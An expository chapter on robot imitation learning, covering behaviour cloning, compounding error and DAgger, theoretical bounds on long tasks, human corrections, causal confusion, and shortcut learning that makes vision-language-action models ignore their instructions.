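Before large neural networks, researchers often fitted a statistical curve to a handful of demonstrations. In *What is the Teacher's Role in Robot Programming by Demonstration?*, Calinon and Billard used this method with six demonstrations to teach a humanoid robot to place a red cylinder on a yellow cube.

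Their program first stretched or compressed every recording to 100 time steps. It then subtracted each object's starting position from the position of the hand, which gave one set of curves relative to the cylinder and another relative to the cube. It fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a few overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to each set. This gave an average path and a measure of how much the demonstrations varied around it at each moment. The curves relative to the cylinder nearly coincided during the grasp, and those relative to the cube came together at the end, when the hand set the cylinder down.

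Little variation means that the position matters at that moment. In a new layout, each object's model gives a hand position, and the program averages these positions, weighting each by 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation. If the cylinder's model gives 20 centimetres with σ = 1 and the cube's gives 30 centimetres with σ = 3, the hand goes to 21 centimetres. The hand's position therefore depends mostly on the cylinder during the grasp and on the cube during the placing.

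After one demonstration, the robot made much the same movement wherever the objects stood. After three, it grasped the cylinder but had difficulty placing it. The teacher then gave further demonstrations with the cube in more varied positions, and after the sixth demonstration the robot succeeded in both new test layouts.

The model could adjust to new starting positions of these two objects, which the robot recognised by colour. It had no information about other objects, and because time drove the movement, it could not respond if somebody moved a cube halfway through. It also averaged the demonstrated paths, so it had the same problem with the vase. Demonstrations on both sides of the vase would give a path through the middle, and their large variation would suggest that the exact position there was unimportant.

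Six demonstrations were enough because the researchers built in the assumption that positions relative to the objects matter. A network that receives only camera images has to learn this from data, which is one reason current models need so much more of it.

### How a vision-language-action model is built

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. One example is LingBot-VLA, which Wu, Lu and colleagues built in three stages (*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, 2026).

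The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL, a model trained on images and text. It can connect the word "cup" with a cup in a picture, but it cannot move a robot arm. So they added a second network, called an action expert, which uses flow matching to produce chunks of 50 actions. Its inputs are three camera views, the instruction and the current joint positions. At every layer, information passes from Qwen2.5-VL to the action expert but not back, so the actions being predicted cannot influence how Qwen2.5-VL processes the scene.

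The second stage was pretraining on about 20,000 hours of demonstrations in which human operators controlled nine types of two-armed robot. Annotators cut the videos into short clips of basic actions, and a larger language model wrote an instruction for each clip. The model still learns to predict what the demonstrator did next, so this is behaviour cloning on a much larger scale.

In the last stage, fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model further on demonstrations of the tasks they wanted the robot to do. For each of 100 tasks, operators recorded 150 demonstrations on a given type of robot and kept the best 130. They moved the objects between recordings so that the model would not memorise one layout.

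*From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, LingBot-VLA 2.0, which used about 60,000 hours of data. Of these, 50,000 came from 20 types of robot and 10,000 from first-person video of people using their hands. The team selected these from about 90,000 hours of robot data and 20,000 of video, discarding recordings with faults such as jerky movements, long periods of standing still and blurred images.

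Combining so many bodies requires a common format for actions. LingBot-VLA 2.0 uses a list of 55 numbers with fixed places for arm joints, hand positions, grippers, fingers, waist, head and wheels, plus four spare places. A robot with one arm and no waist uses only the places for the parts it has, and the program pads the others. Software reconstructs the path of the hands in the human videos and records it in the same format. This is a practical answer to the correspondence problem, although the designers still had to decide which parts of different bodies belong in the same place.

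The hours of training data published for different models are not directly comparable. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of about 38,100 hours, but only about 11,400 are robot demonstrations, and some of those come from simulation. Another 1,900 hours are videos of people. The remaining 24,800 hours, about 65% of the total, are copies of those videos with the human arms replaced by computer-generated robot arms of 15 kinds. The copies add more kinds of robot arm to the training data but no new kitchens or tasks.

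### What copying assumes

All these methods assume that the agent will face situations similar to those in the demonstrations. The loss is an average over recorded observations, so it doesn't directly constrain what the policy does in other situations. Two models can predict every recorded cup movement equally well and still do different things with a bowl. Sampling and chunking change how a policy represents the demonstrated actions, but they don't provide the right action for a situation that nobody demonstrated. Pretraining makes it more likely that the data includes a similar situation.

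Wu, Lu and colleagues tested LingBot-VLA under conditions that closely resembled its demonstrations. They used standardised objects and ran each task on the same robot used to record its demonstrations, but the model completed only about 17% of attempts. Close resemblance is therefore not enough for success on difficult tasks, though the performance of current models drops sharply without it, according to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*.

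*Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes a mismatch between training and use as one of the main obstacles to relying on cloned policies. This mismatch can occur even in the kitchen where the teacher recorded the demonstrations, because a small error by the robot can move its gripper to a position the demonstrations never included.

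## Why do small copying errors grow, and can human corrections stop them?

A small error may put an agent in a position that no demonstration includes. The agent then has no example of how to recover, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the errors begin to compound.

### A driver who never leaves the road

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes an early example, Pomerleau's van-steering network ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, which fed five intermediate units and then 30 output units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network learned to predict the person's steering. Afterwards it could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

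Recording a real driver replaced training on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. Pomerleau reports in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a network trained on pictures of gently curving roads had trouble with sharp bends on a real road. The recordings solved that problem, but a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so every image showed the road from that position. When the network drove alone, it occasionally drifted towards the edge, and the recordings had no examples of steering back from there.

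In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau explains why he rejected having the driver swerve on purpose to show the network how to recover. Someone would have had to switch learning off while the van left the middle of the road and on again for the return, or the network would have learned to swerve off the road too. The driver would also have had to swerve in many different settings, which takes time and is dangerous in traffic.

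Instead, a program computed the missing views. It turned each camera image into 14 more, which showed the road as it would look if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to one side and pointed up to 6 degrees off course. To find the right steering for each view, the program assumed that the van should return to the point the driver had been heading for, at a distance l ahead. If driving straight on would miss that point by a distance d, the van has to follow an arc of radius

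r = (l² + d²) / 2d.

For a van 1 metre to the side of a straight road and a point 20 metres ahead, this gives a radius of about 200 metres, a gentle turn. Pomerleau set l to the distance the van covers in two to three seconds.

A computed view from further right includes ground that the camera never filmed. At first, the program filled this gap by stretching the nearest pixels sideways, which left a smear whose length was closely related to the correct steering direction. The network learned to rely on the smear, which doesn't exist on a real drive. Filling the gap more realistically reduced the steering error on 100 test images by 37%.

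The remedy suited driving because the road is nearly flat and the camera's position is known, so simple geometry gives both the new image and the correct action. It would be much harder to compute what a robot arm's cameras would show after the gripper knocked over a cup, or what the arm should do next.

### How fast errors can add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of the learner's policy and J(π\*) for the expert's. Then

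J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

Until its first error, the learner visits the same states as the expert would, and in those states it errs with an average probability of ε per step. The probability of at least one error in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After the first error, the learner may be in a state that the expert never visited, where ε no longer limits its error rate. In the worst case it errs on every remaining step, making at most T errors in total. The expected number of errors is therefore at most Tε times T, or T²ε.

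With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the probability of finishing the task without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the learner never recovers from its first error, step t goes wrong with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over all 100 steps gives an expected 37 or so wrong steps. (That both numbers are 37 is a coincidence.) If something corrects each error at once, the expected number of wrong steps is Tε = 1. The table adds longer tasks and a smaller error rate.

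| Error rate per step | Steps | Chance of no error | Expected wrong steps, no recovery | Expected wrong steps, immediate correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 37 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 82% | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 61% | 107 | 0.5 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. The two-armed robot of Zhao and colleagues receives 50 commands a second, so 500 steps is only ten seconds of movement.

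Most real tasks lie between the last two columns. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how forgiving a task is with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Moving the cup a centimetre too far left may waste a step or two, but dropping it can waste all the steps that remain. If a policy errs at a rate of ε in the states it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε. For a forgiving task, this limit grows in proportion to T instead of T².

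Behaviour cloning lowers the error rate only in the expert's states, so the learner also needs training data from its own.

### DAgger: labelling the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to collect such data:

1. The expert does the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The learner does the task with this policy, and the program records the states it reaches.
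3. For each of these states, the expert gives the action that it would have taken.
4. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the program keeps the policy that did best in validation.

In step 3 the expert only supplies labels and doesn't stop the learner from making mistakes. If the learner drifts to the edge of the road, the dataset gains a view from the edge, labeled with the steering that leads back. In another version, the expert also chooses some of the actions in step 2, with a smaller share each round. This keeps early, clumsy policies from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach.

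Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A human expert provided the steering, and the learner used a linear formula to calculate a steering angle from a small image five times a second. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples. With plain behaviour cloning, adding more expert laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes the policies from all rounds at random, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

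The second test was a version of Super Mario Bros. in which the expert was a planning program. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never showed what to do right next to one. With DAgger, the learner also got stuck in early rounds, but it then received the correct action for that position and learned to free itself. It travelled an average distance of about 3,000 on stages roughly 4,250 long, so it still failed to finish many of them.

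The paper also proves a bound that depends on ε_N, the error rate of the best single policy on the data from all N rounds. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the trained policies has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant. The proof requires a strongly convex loss function, which has one well-defined minimum. This suits linear formulas but not today's large neural networks. The bound is also looser when ε_N is large, and ε_N may well be larger than the ε of behaviour cloning. A policy that has to be right in the middle of the road, at its edge and right up against an obstacle has more to learn than one that only has to copy good driving.

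### Do long tasks always make cloning worse?

Later theory disagrees about how serious the problem is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the length of a task need not matter at all. Their main result makes four assumptions:

- The set Π of policies that training can choose from contains the expert's own policy.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every time step, so that Π doesn't grow with T.
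- The expert always takes the same action in the same state.
- Training minimises the logarithmic loss, −log π(a | o), summed over whole demonstrations.

Let n be the number of demonstrations, R the highest total reward that an attempt can earn, and |Π| the number of policies in the set. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

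8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

T does not appear in this formula. Suppose an attempt earns 1 point for success and 0 for failure, there are a million candidate policies, and δ is 5%. About 1,400 demonstrations are enough to bring the learner's success rate within 10 percentage points of the expert's, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If the agent can earn up to 1 point at every step, R equals T, and the shortfall can grow in proportion to T but not to T².

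Foster and colleagues directly bound the probability that the learner departs from the expert at any point in an attempt. Until the first departure both follow the same path, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting, and the expert's demonstrations are enough to estimate it. It shrinks as n grows, whatever the length of the task. This result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which still holds for a given ε. Ross and Bagnell start from the error rate per step and multiply it by T to cover a whole attempt.

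Foster and colleagues also prove that corrections of the kind DAgger uses cannot improve on this result in general. Such corrections can help if the policy has separate parameters for each time step, but that is rare in practice. The result is also weaker for an expert that varies its actions at random. If there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T². Human demonstrators vary their actions, so this may matter for robots.

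More laps by the expert didn't help the kart, most likely because the first assumption didn't hold. A linear formula applied to a tiny image probably cannot reproduce a person's steering, however much data it gets. In the Mario test, the planning program had access to the game's internal state, but the learner didn't. Robots face the same difficulty when a teacher reacts to something outside the camera's view. This situation is known as misspecification. Foster and colleagues leave a thorough study of it to others, and *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) examines interactive methods for it.

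Another obstacle is that robot actions are usually continuous. Both the T²ε bound and the result of Foster and colleagues rely on counting how often the learner matches the expert exactly, or on a similarly strict measure. This works for a choice between four buttons. But if the expert turns a joint by 30 degrees and the learner turns it by 30.01, such a measure counts that as an error, and the learner is wrong at practically every step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) therefore measure the size of the errors.

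Simchowitz and colleagues make assumptions that seem favourable to the learner. The expert is deterministic and smooth, so it takes similar actions in similar states. The physical system is stable, so disturbances die away exponentially whether or not the expert is controlling it. The learner gets only demonstrations and doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. The researchers prove that in some tasks of this kind, the error of every smooth, deterministic policy when it acts exceeds the error achievable on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with T. The proof doesn't depend on the training method, so it also applies to inverse reinforcement learning when the learner gets no further practice.

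Stability strongly affects how far small errors accumulate. Suppose a policy makes a new error of 1 millimetre at every step. If existing errors shrink by 5% per step, the total never exceeds 2 centimetres, but if they grow by 5% per step, it reaches 2.6 metres after 100 steps.

The learner's own reactions can put a stable system in the second situation. The proof considers two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the demonstrations are too few to tell which one the learner faces. Each expert's reactions keep its own system stable but make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that does imitate the expert well makes one of the two systems unstable.

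Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system built to be difficult in this way. Plain behaviour cloning with squared error drifted far from the expert's path. A diffusion policy drifted less, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the drift further. Random commands caused larger errors at first, but these didn't build up, and random commands eventually did better than every learned policy.

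Diffusion policies and chunking fall outside the proof because they are not simple smooth rules from the current state to one action. Even plain behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert's actions keep the system stable. This supports Pomerleau's decision to add views from beside the middle of the road. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

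These results concern the hardest tasks of a given kind, and an ordinary task may be much easier. Foster and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker, which also has continuous actions, and found that its shortfall did not depend on how long it had to walk. Neither proof can establish how many real robot tasks resemble the walker and how many resemble the difficult system, so this has to be determined empirically.

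### When a person takes over

DAgger is awkward for a human expert. The planning program in the Mario test could label thousands of states automatically, but a person would have to move a joystick that has no effect on the kart. To label states for a two-armed robot like that of Zhao and colleagues, a person would have to give 14 joint and gripper positions 50 times a second for arms they don't control.

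Interventions are easier for people. The robot works by itself while a person watches, takes the controls when something goes wrong, and steers the robot back. The system stores the correction as a new demonstration that starts from a state the robot reached through its own error. A careful supervisor, however, will take over before the cup falls, so the data show how to recover from a poor grip but not what to do about a cup lying on its side.

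*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) describes a classroom study in which the person stepped in even earlier, before the robot acted. Children aged 8 to 10 played a game about food chains on a large touchscreen, moving animals to their food to keep them alive. A small humanoid robot could congratulate or encourage the child, repeat the rules, draw attention to something on the screen, or move an animal towards its food. It had 655 possible actions, and its policy received 210 numbers about the game and the child, such as each animal's energy and the time since the child last touched the screen.

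A psychology PhD student taught the robot using a tablet. At first she chose every action. The program stored her choices and soon began to propose actions based on similar past situations. She could approve a proposal, cancel it or pick another action. If she did nothing, the robot carried out the proposal after a short delay. For the actions she chose, she could also mark which parts of the game had mattered, so the program could ignore the rest of its 210 input numbers. This probably helps explain how the robot could learn from only 25 children in a little over three hours.

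Senft and colleagues compared three groups of 25 children. The first group had a robot supervised by its teacher, the second had the robot acting alone on what it had learned, and the third had a passive robot that only gave the initial instructions. Children in the first two groups discovered more of the correct pairs of animal and food than those in the third, with no clear difference between the first two. The robot acting alone chose some kinds of action more often than the teacher had and others less often, but its timing was similar to hers. Tests before and after the game showed no difference between the groups in what the children learned.

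The teacher's work didn't decrease over the 25 sessions, although the researchers had also expected it to as the robot improved. The numbers of proposals she accepted, proposals she rejected and actions she started herself stayed roughly constant. In the first minute with the 23rd child, the robot made eight proposals and she approved two. She said the robot had become easy to control, but that she still tended to block its proposals even when they were good. The researchers mainly attribute this to the robot making proposals too often, which left her too little time to judge them.

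The study had only one teacher, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to her and how much to the method. Senft and colleagues also acknowledge that the passive robot is a weak comparison. A robot that gave encouragement at random, or followed a few hand-written rules, might have done as well as the trained one.

The study is only a limited test of whether corrections stop compounding error. A cancelled proposal never takes effect, so the program learns that the action was wrong but not what to do after it. Cancelling proposals protected the children, whereas DAgger depends on letting the learner's mistakes happen. The difference may not matter much in this game, since a "well done" at the wrong moment hardly changes what happens next, but it could matter a great deal for a car or a robot arm.

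People also produce data slowly compared with how much current methods use. In *From Evaluating to Teaching*, another paper about the classroom robot, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues calculate that a person giving one example per second would need more than 250 hours to give a million. A car that has to brake in an emergency can't wait for a person's approval, and a teacher under time pressure makes mistakes that end up in the training data. The classroom teacher made a few and had a button for deleting them. But the researchers had assumed that she would always be right, so they hadn't planned for how her mistakes might affect the children.

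### Scenarios the learner never entered

Corrections improve the policy in the states the learner reached while someone was correcting it. Ross and colleagues trained and tested the kart on a single track, so its record of never falling off applies to that track. The Mario stages were new each time, but the same generator produced them at the same difficulty. The classroom robot met new children when it acted alone, but they were the same age, came from the same two schools and played the same game. DAgger's guarantee is likewise limited to the states the learner reaches in the task it trains on. If the kart moves to a track with tighter bends, the guarantee no longer applies, and the expert may have to start correcting again.

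A small change in conditions was enough to make ALVINN drive badly. Pomerleau trained it on a poorly marked dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, because it had learned to steer mainly by the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. The training data included the usual computed views, shifted and rotated to show small departures from the middle of the road, but the ditch was on the right in all of them.

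## Why do agents learn the wrong cue from correct demonstrations?

Demonstrations show what a person did but not why, so several rules usually fit them, and some of those rules fail in new situations. On ALVINN's dirt road, for example, the ditch predicted the driver's steering as well as the road did. A cue that predicts the right action in the training data but not in new situations is called a shortcut.

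### Three rules that fit the same demonstrations

Suppose a teacher records 50 demonstrations in which a robot arm picks up a red cup on the left of a counter, with a blue bowl on the right. At least three rules fit all 50: "go to the cup", "go to red" and "go left". The table shows what the arm would pick up under each rule in the recorded scene and in three new ones.

| Scene | "Go to the cup" | "Go to red" | "Go left" |
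| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cup left, blue bowl right (training) | Cup | Cup | Cup |
| Red cup right, blue bowl left | Cup | Cup | Bowl |
| Blue cup left, red bowl right | Cup | Bowl | Cup |
| Blue cup right, red bowl left | Cup | Bowl | Bowl |

In the training scene, all three rules produce the same action, so they have the same behaviour-cloning loss. Another 5,000 recordings of that scene wouldn't change this. Testing the policy on held-out recordings wouldn't distinguish the rules either, because the cup is red and on the left in those too. A recording of the second scene would rule out "go left" but not "go to red", while a recording of the last scene would rule out both.

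When several cues fit the demonstrations equally well, which one the network learns depends on which it picks up most easily. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) suggest that networks learn simple patterns first and favour cues that differ a lot between parts of a dataset. In the pooled Open X-Embodiment dataset, the images differ more between collections than the wording of the instructions does. In simulation, Xing and colleagues instructed three models trained on this dataset to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different collection.

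### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), an influential early account of the problem, describes a thought experiment in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the full view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, while the other receives the same view with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only after somebody brakes. Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it.

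To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks: driving a car up a mountain, controlling a one-legged hopping robot, and playing three Atari games. They trained two policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, but also gave one of them the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. Both policies predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings almost perfectly. When they acted for themselves, the policy with more information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other or never caught up. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better than the other policy but scored lower.

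Wang and colleagues ran a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V without planting a misleading input. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't. But it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely.

Their remedy has two steps. First, they train a single network to act on any subset of its n inputs by switching inputs off at random and marking which ones are missing. This covers 2ⁿ candidate rules, or about a billion for the 30 numbers that described a Pong screen. Second, the agent finds out which candidate works. It can try different subsets and use only the total reward of each attempt to estimate, by regression, how much each input helps or hurts. Alternatively, an expert can label the states in which the candidates'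 actions differ most. In the cup example, those states would be scenes like the last three rows of the table.

Trying out subsets identified the right inputs for the mountain car and the hopping robot in tens of attempts. It also removed the disadvantage in two of the three Atari games and reduced it in the third. The version with expert labels needed far fewer labels than DAgger on the first two tasks but didn't work on the games. Trying out subsets is therefore the better version, but it needs a reward for each attempt, even if only a single number, and that may not be available. The method also assumes that each input is either relevant or irrelevant, and performance fell when de Haan and colleagues mixed the mountain car's inputs together.

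Later researchers narrowed the problem and disputed its name. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) concentrates on the common case in which a policy repeats the previous action, and its method doesn't require the agent to practise during training. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that de Haan and colleagues' tests contain no true causal confounder, because the learner observes everything that matters. They argue that plain behaviour cloning would therefore find the right rule if it had unlimited data from every kind of situation. They blame limited data, or a model that cannot represent the expert, and say that feedback makes the errors worse. For example, a car that brakes by mistake then has "brake" as its previous action, so it goes on braking. They agree that causes hidden from the learner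 would defeat cloning even with unlimited data. By this reasoning, the agent in the cup task needs demonstrations in more scenes rather than a causal theory, since the cup, its colour and its position are all visible.

Other remedies provide some of the missing information about why the demonstrator acted as they did. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies a task's starting state to find out which inputs to hide from the policy. This method needs neither a reward nor further questions to the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the demonstrator was looking. The classroom robot's teacher gave similar information when she marked what had mattered in the game.

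Copying the last action is still a problem in current systems. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a policy on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight to steer a simulated drone through forests. On held-out recordings, its typical error was 0.02 metres per second, yet it completed none of 60 missions. When Lee replaced only the drone's last command with one from another frame, the new command changed by 0.85 metres per second. Replacing only the camera image or the destination changed it by 0.01. The policy was repeating its last command almost regardless of the trees. When Lee removed the last command from the inputs, the policy copied the drone's measured speed instead. A round of DAgger raised success to 21%, but a second round lowered it to 13%, and the policies still copied the last command on the expert's frames. These results come from one simulator, with one training run per method.

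### How a shortcut differs from compounding error

Compounding error takes time to build up, but a shortcut can fail on the first step. An arm that has learned "go left" reaches for the bowl instead of the intended object as soon as somebody swaps the two, even if it has made no earlier mistake. An experimenter can detect compounding error by running the policy for longer in the training scene, but has to change something in the scene to detect a shortcut.

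Foster and colleagues showed that more demonstrations of the same kind can reduce compounding error, but these demonstrations don't reveal that the agent has learned a shortcut. The rule "go left" matches the expert's actions in every training scene, so it fully satisfies Foster and colleagues' guarantee. A person correcting the agent can miss the shortcut too. If they supervise the arm at the original counter, they see it pick up the cup each time and have no reason to step in.

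Lee's drone had both problems. From the start, it relied on the wrong cue, its own last command. Each new command became part of the next input, so nothing corrected the drift.

### Does the robot grasp the object that the instruction names?

A robot can grasp an object well but still choose the wrong one. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these two abilities. A simulated arm at a table with an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker pen receives an instruction such as "grasp the mug". The target changes with the instruction, but the movement needed stays much the same.

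The researchers made the scenes more random in four stages. In the first, each object stayed within its own area of 4 by 6 centimetres, about as much variation as in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. The areas grew to 8 by 12 centimetres in the second stage and 12 by 16 in the third, and in the last any object could be anywhere on a surface of 35 by 50 centimetres. At each stage they retrained the policy on demonstrations from that stage, so it was always tested on the kind of scene it had learned from.

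People didn't record these demonstrations. Reinforcement-learning agents with access to the exact positions of the objects produced them, and the researchers kept only successful attempts. This made it possible to collect up to 100,000 demonstrations. They tested two vision-language-action models, SmolVLA with 450 million parameters and π0.5 with 3.6 billion, on 100 attempts per setting, and measured three things:

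- whether the arm held the named object at the end;
- whether it grasped any object at any point;
- whether it ended within 5 centimetres of the named object.

In the table, an arrow leads from the result with the smaller dataset to the result with the larger one.

| Area for each object | Model | Demonstrations | Held named object | Grasped any object | Reached named object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
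| 4 × 6 cm | SmolVLA | Similar to LIBERO | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 × 12 cm | SmolVLA | 500 → 1,000 | 37 → 42% | 48 → 54% | 93 → 100% |
| 12 × 16 cm | SmolVLA | 1,000 → 5,000 | 41 → 48% | 50 → 55% | 100 → 100% |
| 12 × 16 cm | π0.5 | 1,000 → 5,000 | 10 → 18% | 11 → 22% | 60 → 67% |
| Whole surface | SmolVLA | 10,000 → 100,000 | 2 → 1% | 12 → 10% | 4 → 4% |
| Whole surface | π0.5 | 10,000 → 100,000 | 4 → 6% | 13 → 15% | 11 → 16% |

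Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies keep the skill of grasping but increasingly fail to choose the right object. The middle rows don't support this very well. With areas of 12 by 16 centimetres and 1,000 demonstrations, SmolVLA failed in 59 attempts and grasped nothing in 50 of those. It always ended near the right object, so most of these failures were missed grasps.

A second experiment gives much clearer evidence of a shortcut. The researchers returned to the small areas but let each object appear in three of the five places during training. They then tested SmolVLA with each object in the two places where it had not appeared, so the objects and places were familiar and only the combinations were new.

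| Measure | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held named object | 44% | 0% |
| Grasped any object | 57% | 31% |
| Reached named object | 100% | 2% |

An arm choosing at random among the five objects would reach the right one about 20% of the time. SmolVLA reached it only 2% of the time, so it wasn't guessing. It had probably learned a rule such as "the mug is in one of these three places", a more elaborate version of "go left". It could pick out the correct place among those three, but this didn't carry over to the other two. The arm still grasped something in almost a third of attempts, so it could sometimes grasp an object even when it had chosen the wrong one.

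### Changing the instruction and keeping the scene

The same shortcut appears when the objects stay where they are and only the instruction changes. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, gave four robot models a familiar simulated scene but named a different object from the one paired with it in the training demonstrations. The models went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts and for the new one in 0.5% to 13%. All four had succeeded in at least 98% of attempts with the original instructions, so their ordinary scores did not reveal the problem. In six real scenes, π0.5 approached the old object 81% of the time and the new one 11%.

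*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) points out that demonstrations for a given scene often cover only a few tasks. If the kitchen with the red cup always comes with the instruction "pick up the cup", the image alone is enough to predict the action, and training does little to make the model use the words.

The models don't ignore language completely. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, success fell in every set of tasks, in some cases from over 97% to below 12%. They also trained a simple classifier on the internal signals of two of the models, and it identified the newly named object almost perfectly. This is not very surprising, because the classifier used the part of the model that processes the instruction, but it does rule out the explanation that the model had lost the new name before choosing an action.

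### Do varied data break the false correlation?

A teacher can remove a false cue by varying the scenes, but the agent may still not learn the correct rule. If the cup is on the right in half of the recordings, for example, "go left" no longer fits them all. In the last stage of the experiment by Emukpere and colleagues, every object could appear anywhere, so position no longer identified the right one. SmolVLA still held the right object in only 1% of attempts after 100,000 demonstrations, and π0.5 in 6%.

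However, that stage also made grasping much harder. With one object on the table, and therefore no choice to make, SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of attempts after 10,000 demonstrations. With two objects it succeeded in 2%, compared with the roughly 7% expected if it had grasped equally well and chosen at random. It grasped any object in only 4% of attempts, down from 24%, so the second object disrupted its grasping as well as its choice. For π0.5, the researchers trained only the part that produces actions, not the part that processes images, which may have limited its performance. The result is good evidence that a large, varied dataset can be insufficient, but weak evidence about why.

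Xing and colleagues tested the effect of more varied demonstrations without making the movement harder. They trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on a real arm with two sets of demonstrations, each with its own target object and camera position. When they combined one set's instruction with the other's camera position, the arm succeeded only 20% of the time and often did the task demonstrated from that camera position. They then added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both positions. Success rose to 75% and the arm stopped using camera position to choose its task, although the first two objects were still filmed from only one position each.

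Their theory explains why variety within each set matters. They measure how much an irrelevant factor, such as the camera position, reveals about a relevant one, such as the target, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). For two equally large sets that share no targets and no camera positions, the value is

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of targets and of camera positions in both sets, measured in bits. With one target and one position per set, C is 0 and the value is 1. With four equally common targets and four equally common positions per set, each of the four terms is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the value falls to 1/3. The formula assumes that, within a set, every target appears equally often from every position.

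More varied demonstrations can do harm if the variation is correlated with the task. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. Success in new combinations of task and camera position fell to zero, because the position identified the task exactly. Similarly, a teacher who films a cup in ten rooms and a bowl in ten other rooms has varied the background, but an agent can still tell the objects apart by the room.

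Changing the model or its training can also help. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) finds that how readily a vision-language-action model learns visual shortcuts depends substantially on the vision-language model it is built on. It proposes a training method that discourages these shortcuts and often eliminates them.

The most encouraging result for varied data comes from *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its simulated scenes contained several objects that the robot could equally well pick up, so only the instruction identified the target. After training on 100 demonstrations per task, π0.5 reached the named object in 74% of scenes with unfamiliar objects. When the researchers named a different object in the same scenes, it reached the new target in 72%. In the simulated scenes of Jiang and colleagues, the same model had gone for the newly named object only 13% of the time.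 The tasks and scoring differ, so the 72% and 13% aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the training data matter a great deal.

Even then, the instruction only partly controlled what the robot did. When Zhao and colleagues left it blank or named an object that wasn't there, π0.5 still reached for something in at least 99% of attempts and lifted it in about 65%. Every training demonstration had ended with the robot picking something up, so the rule "always grasp something" fitted the data as well as "grasp only the named object".

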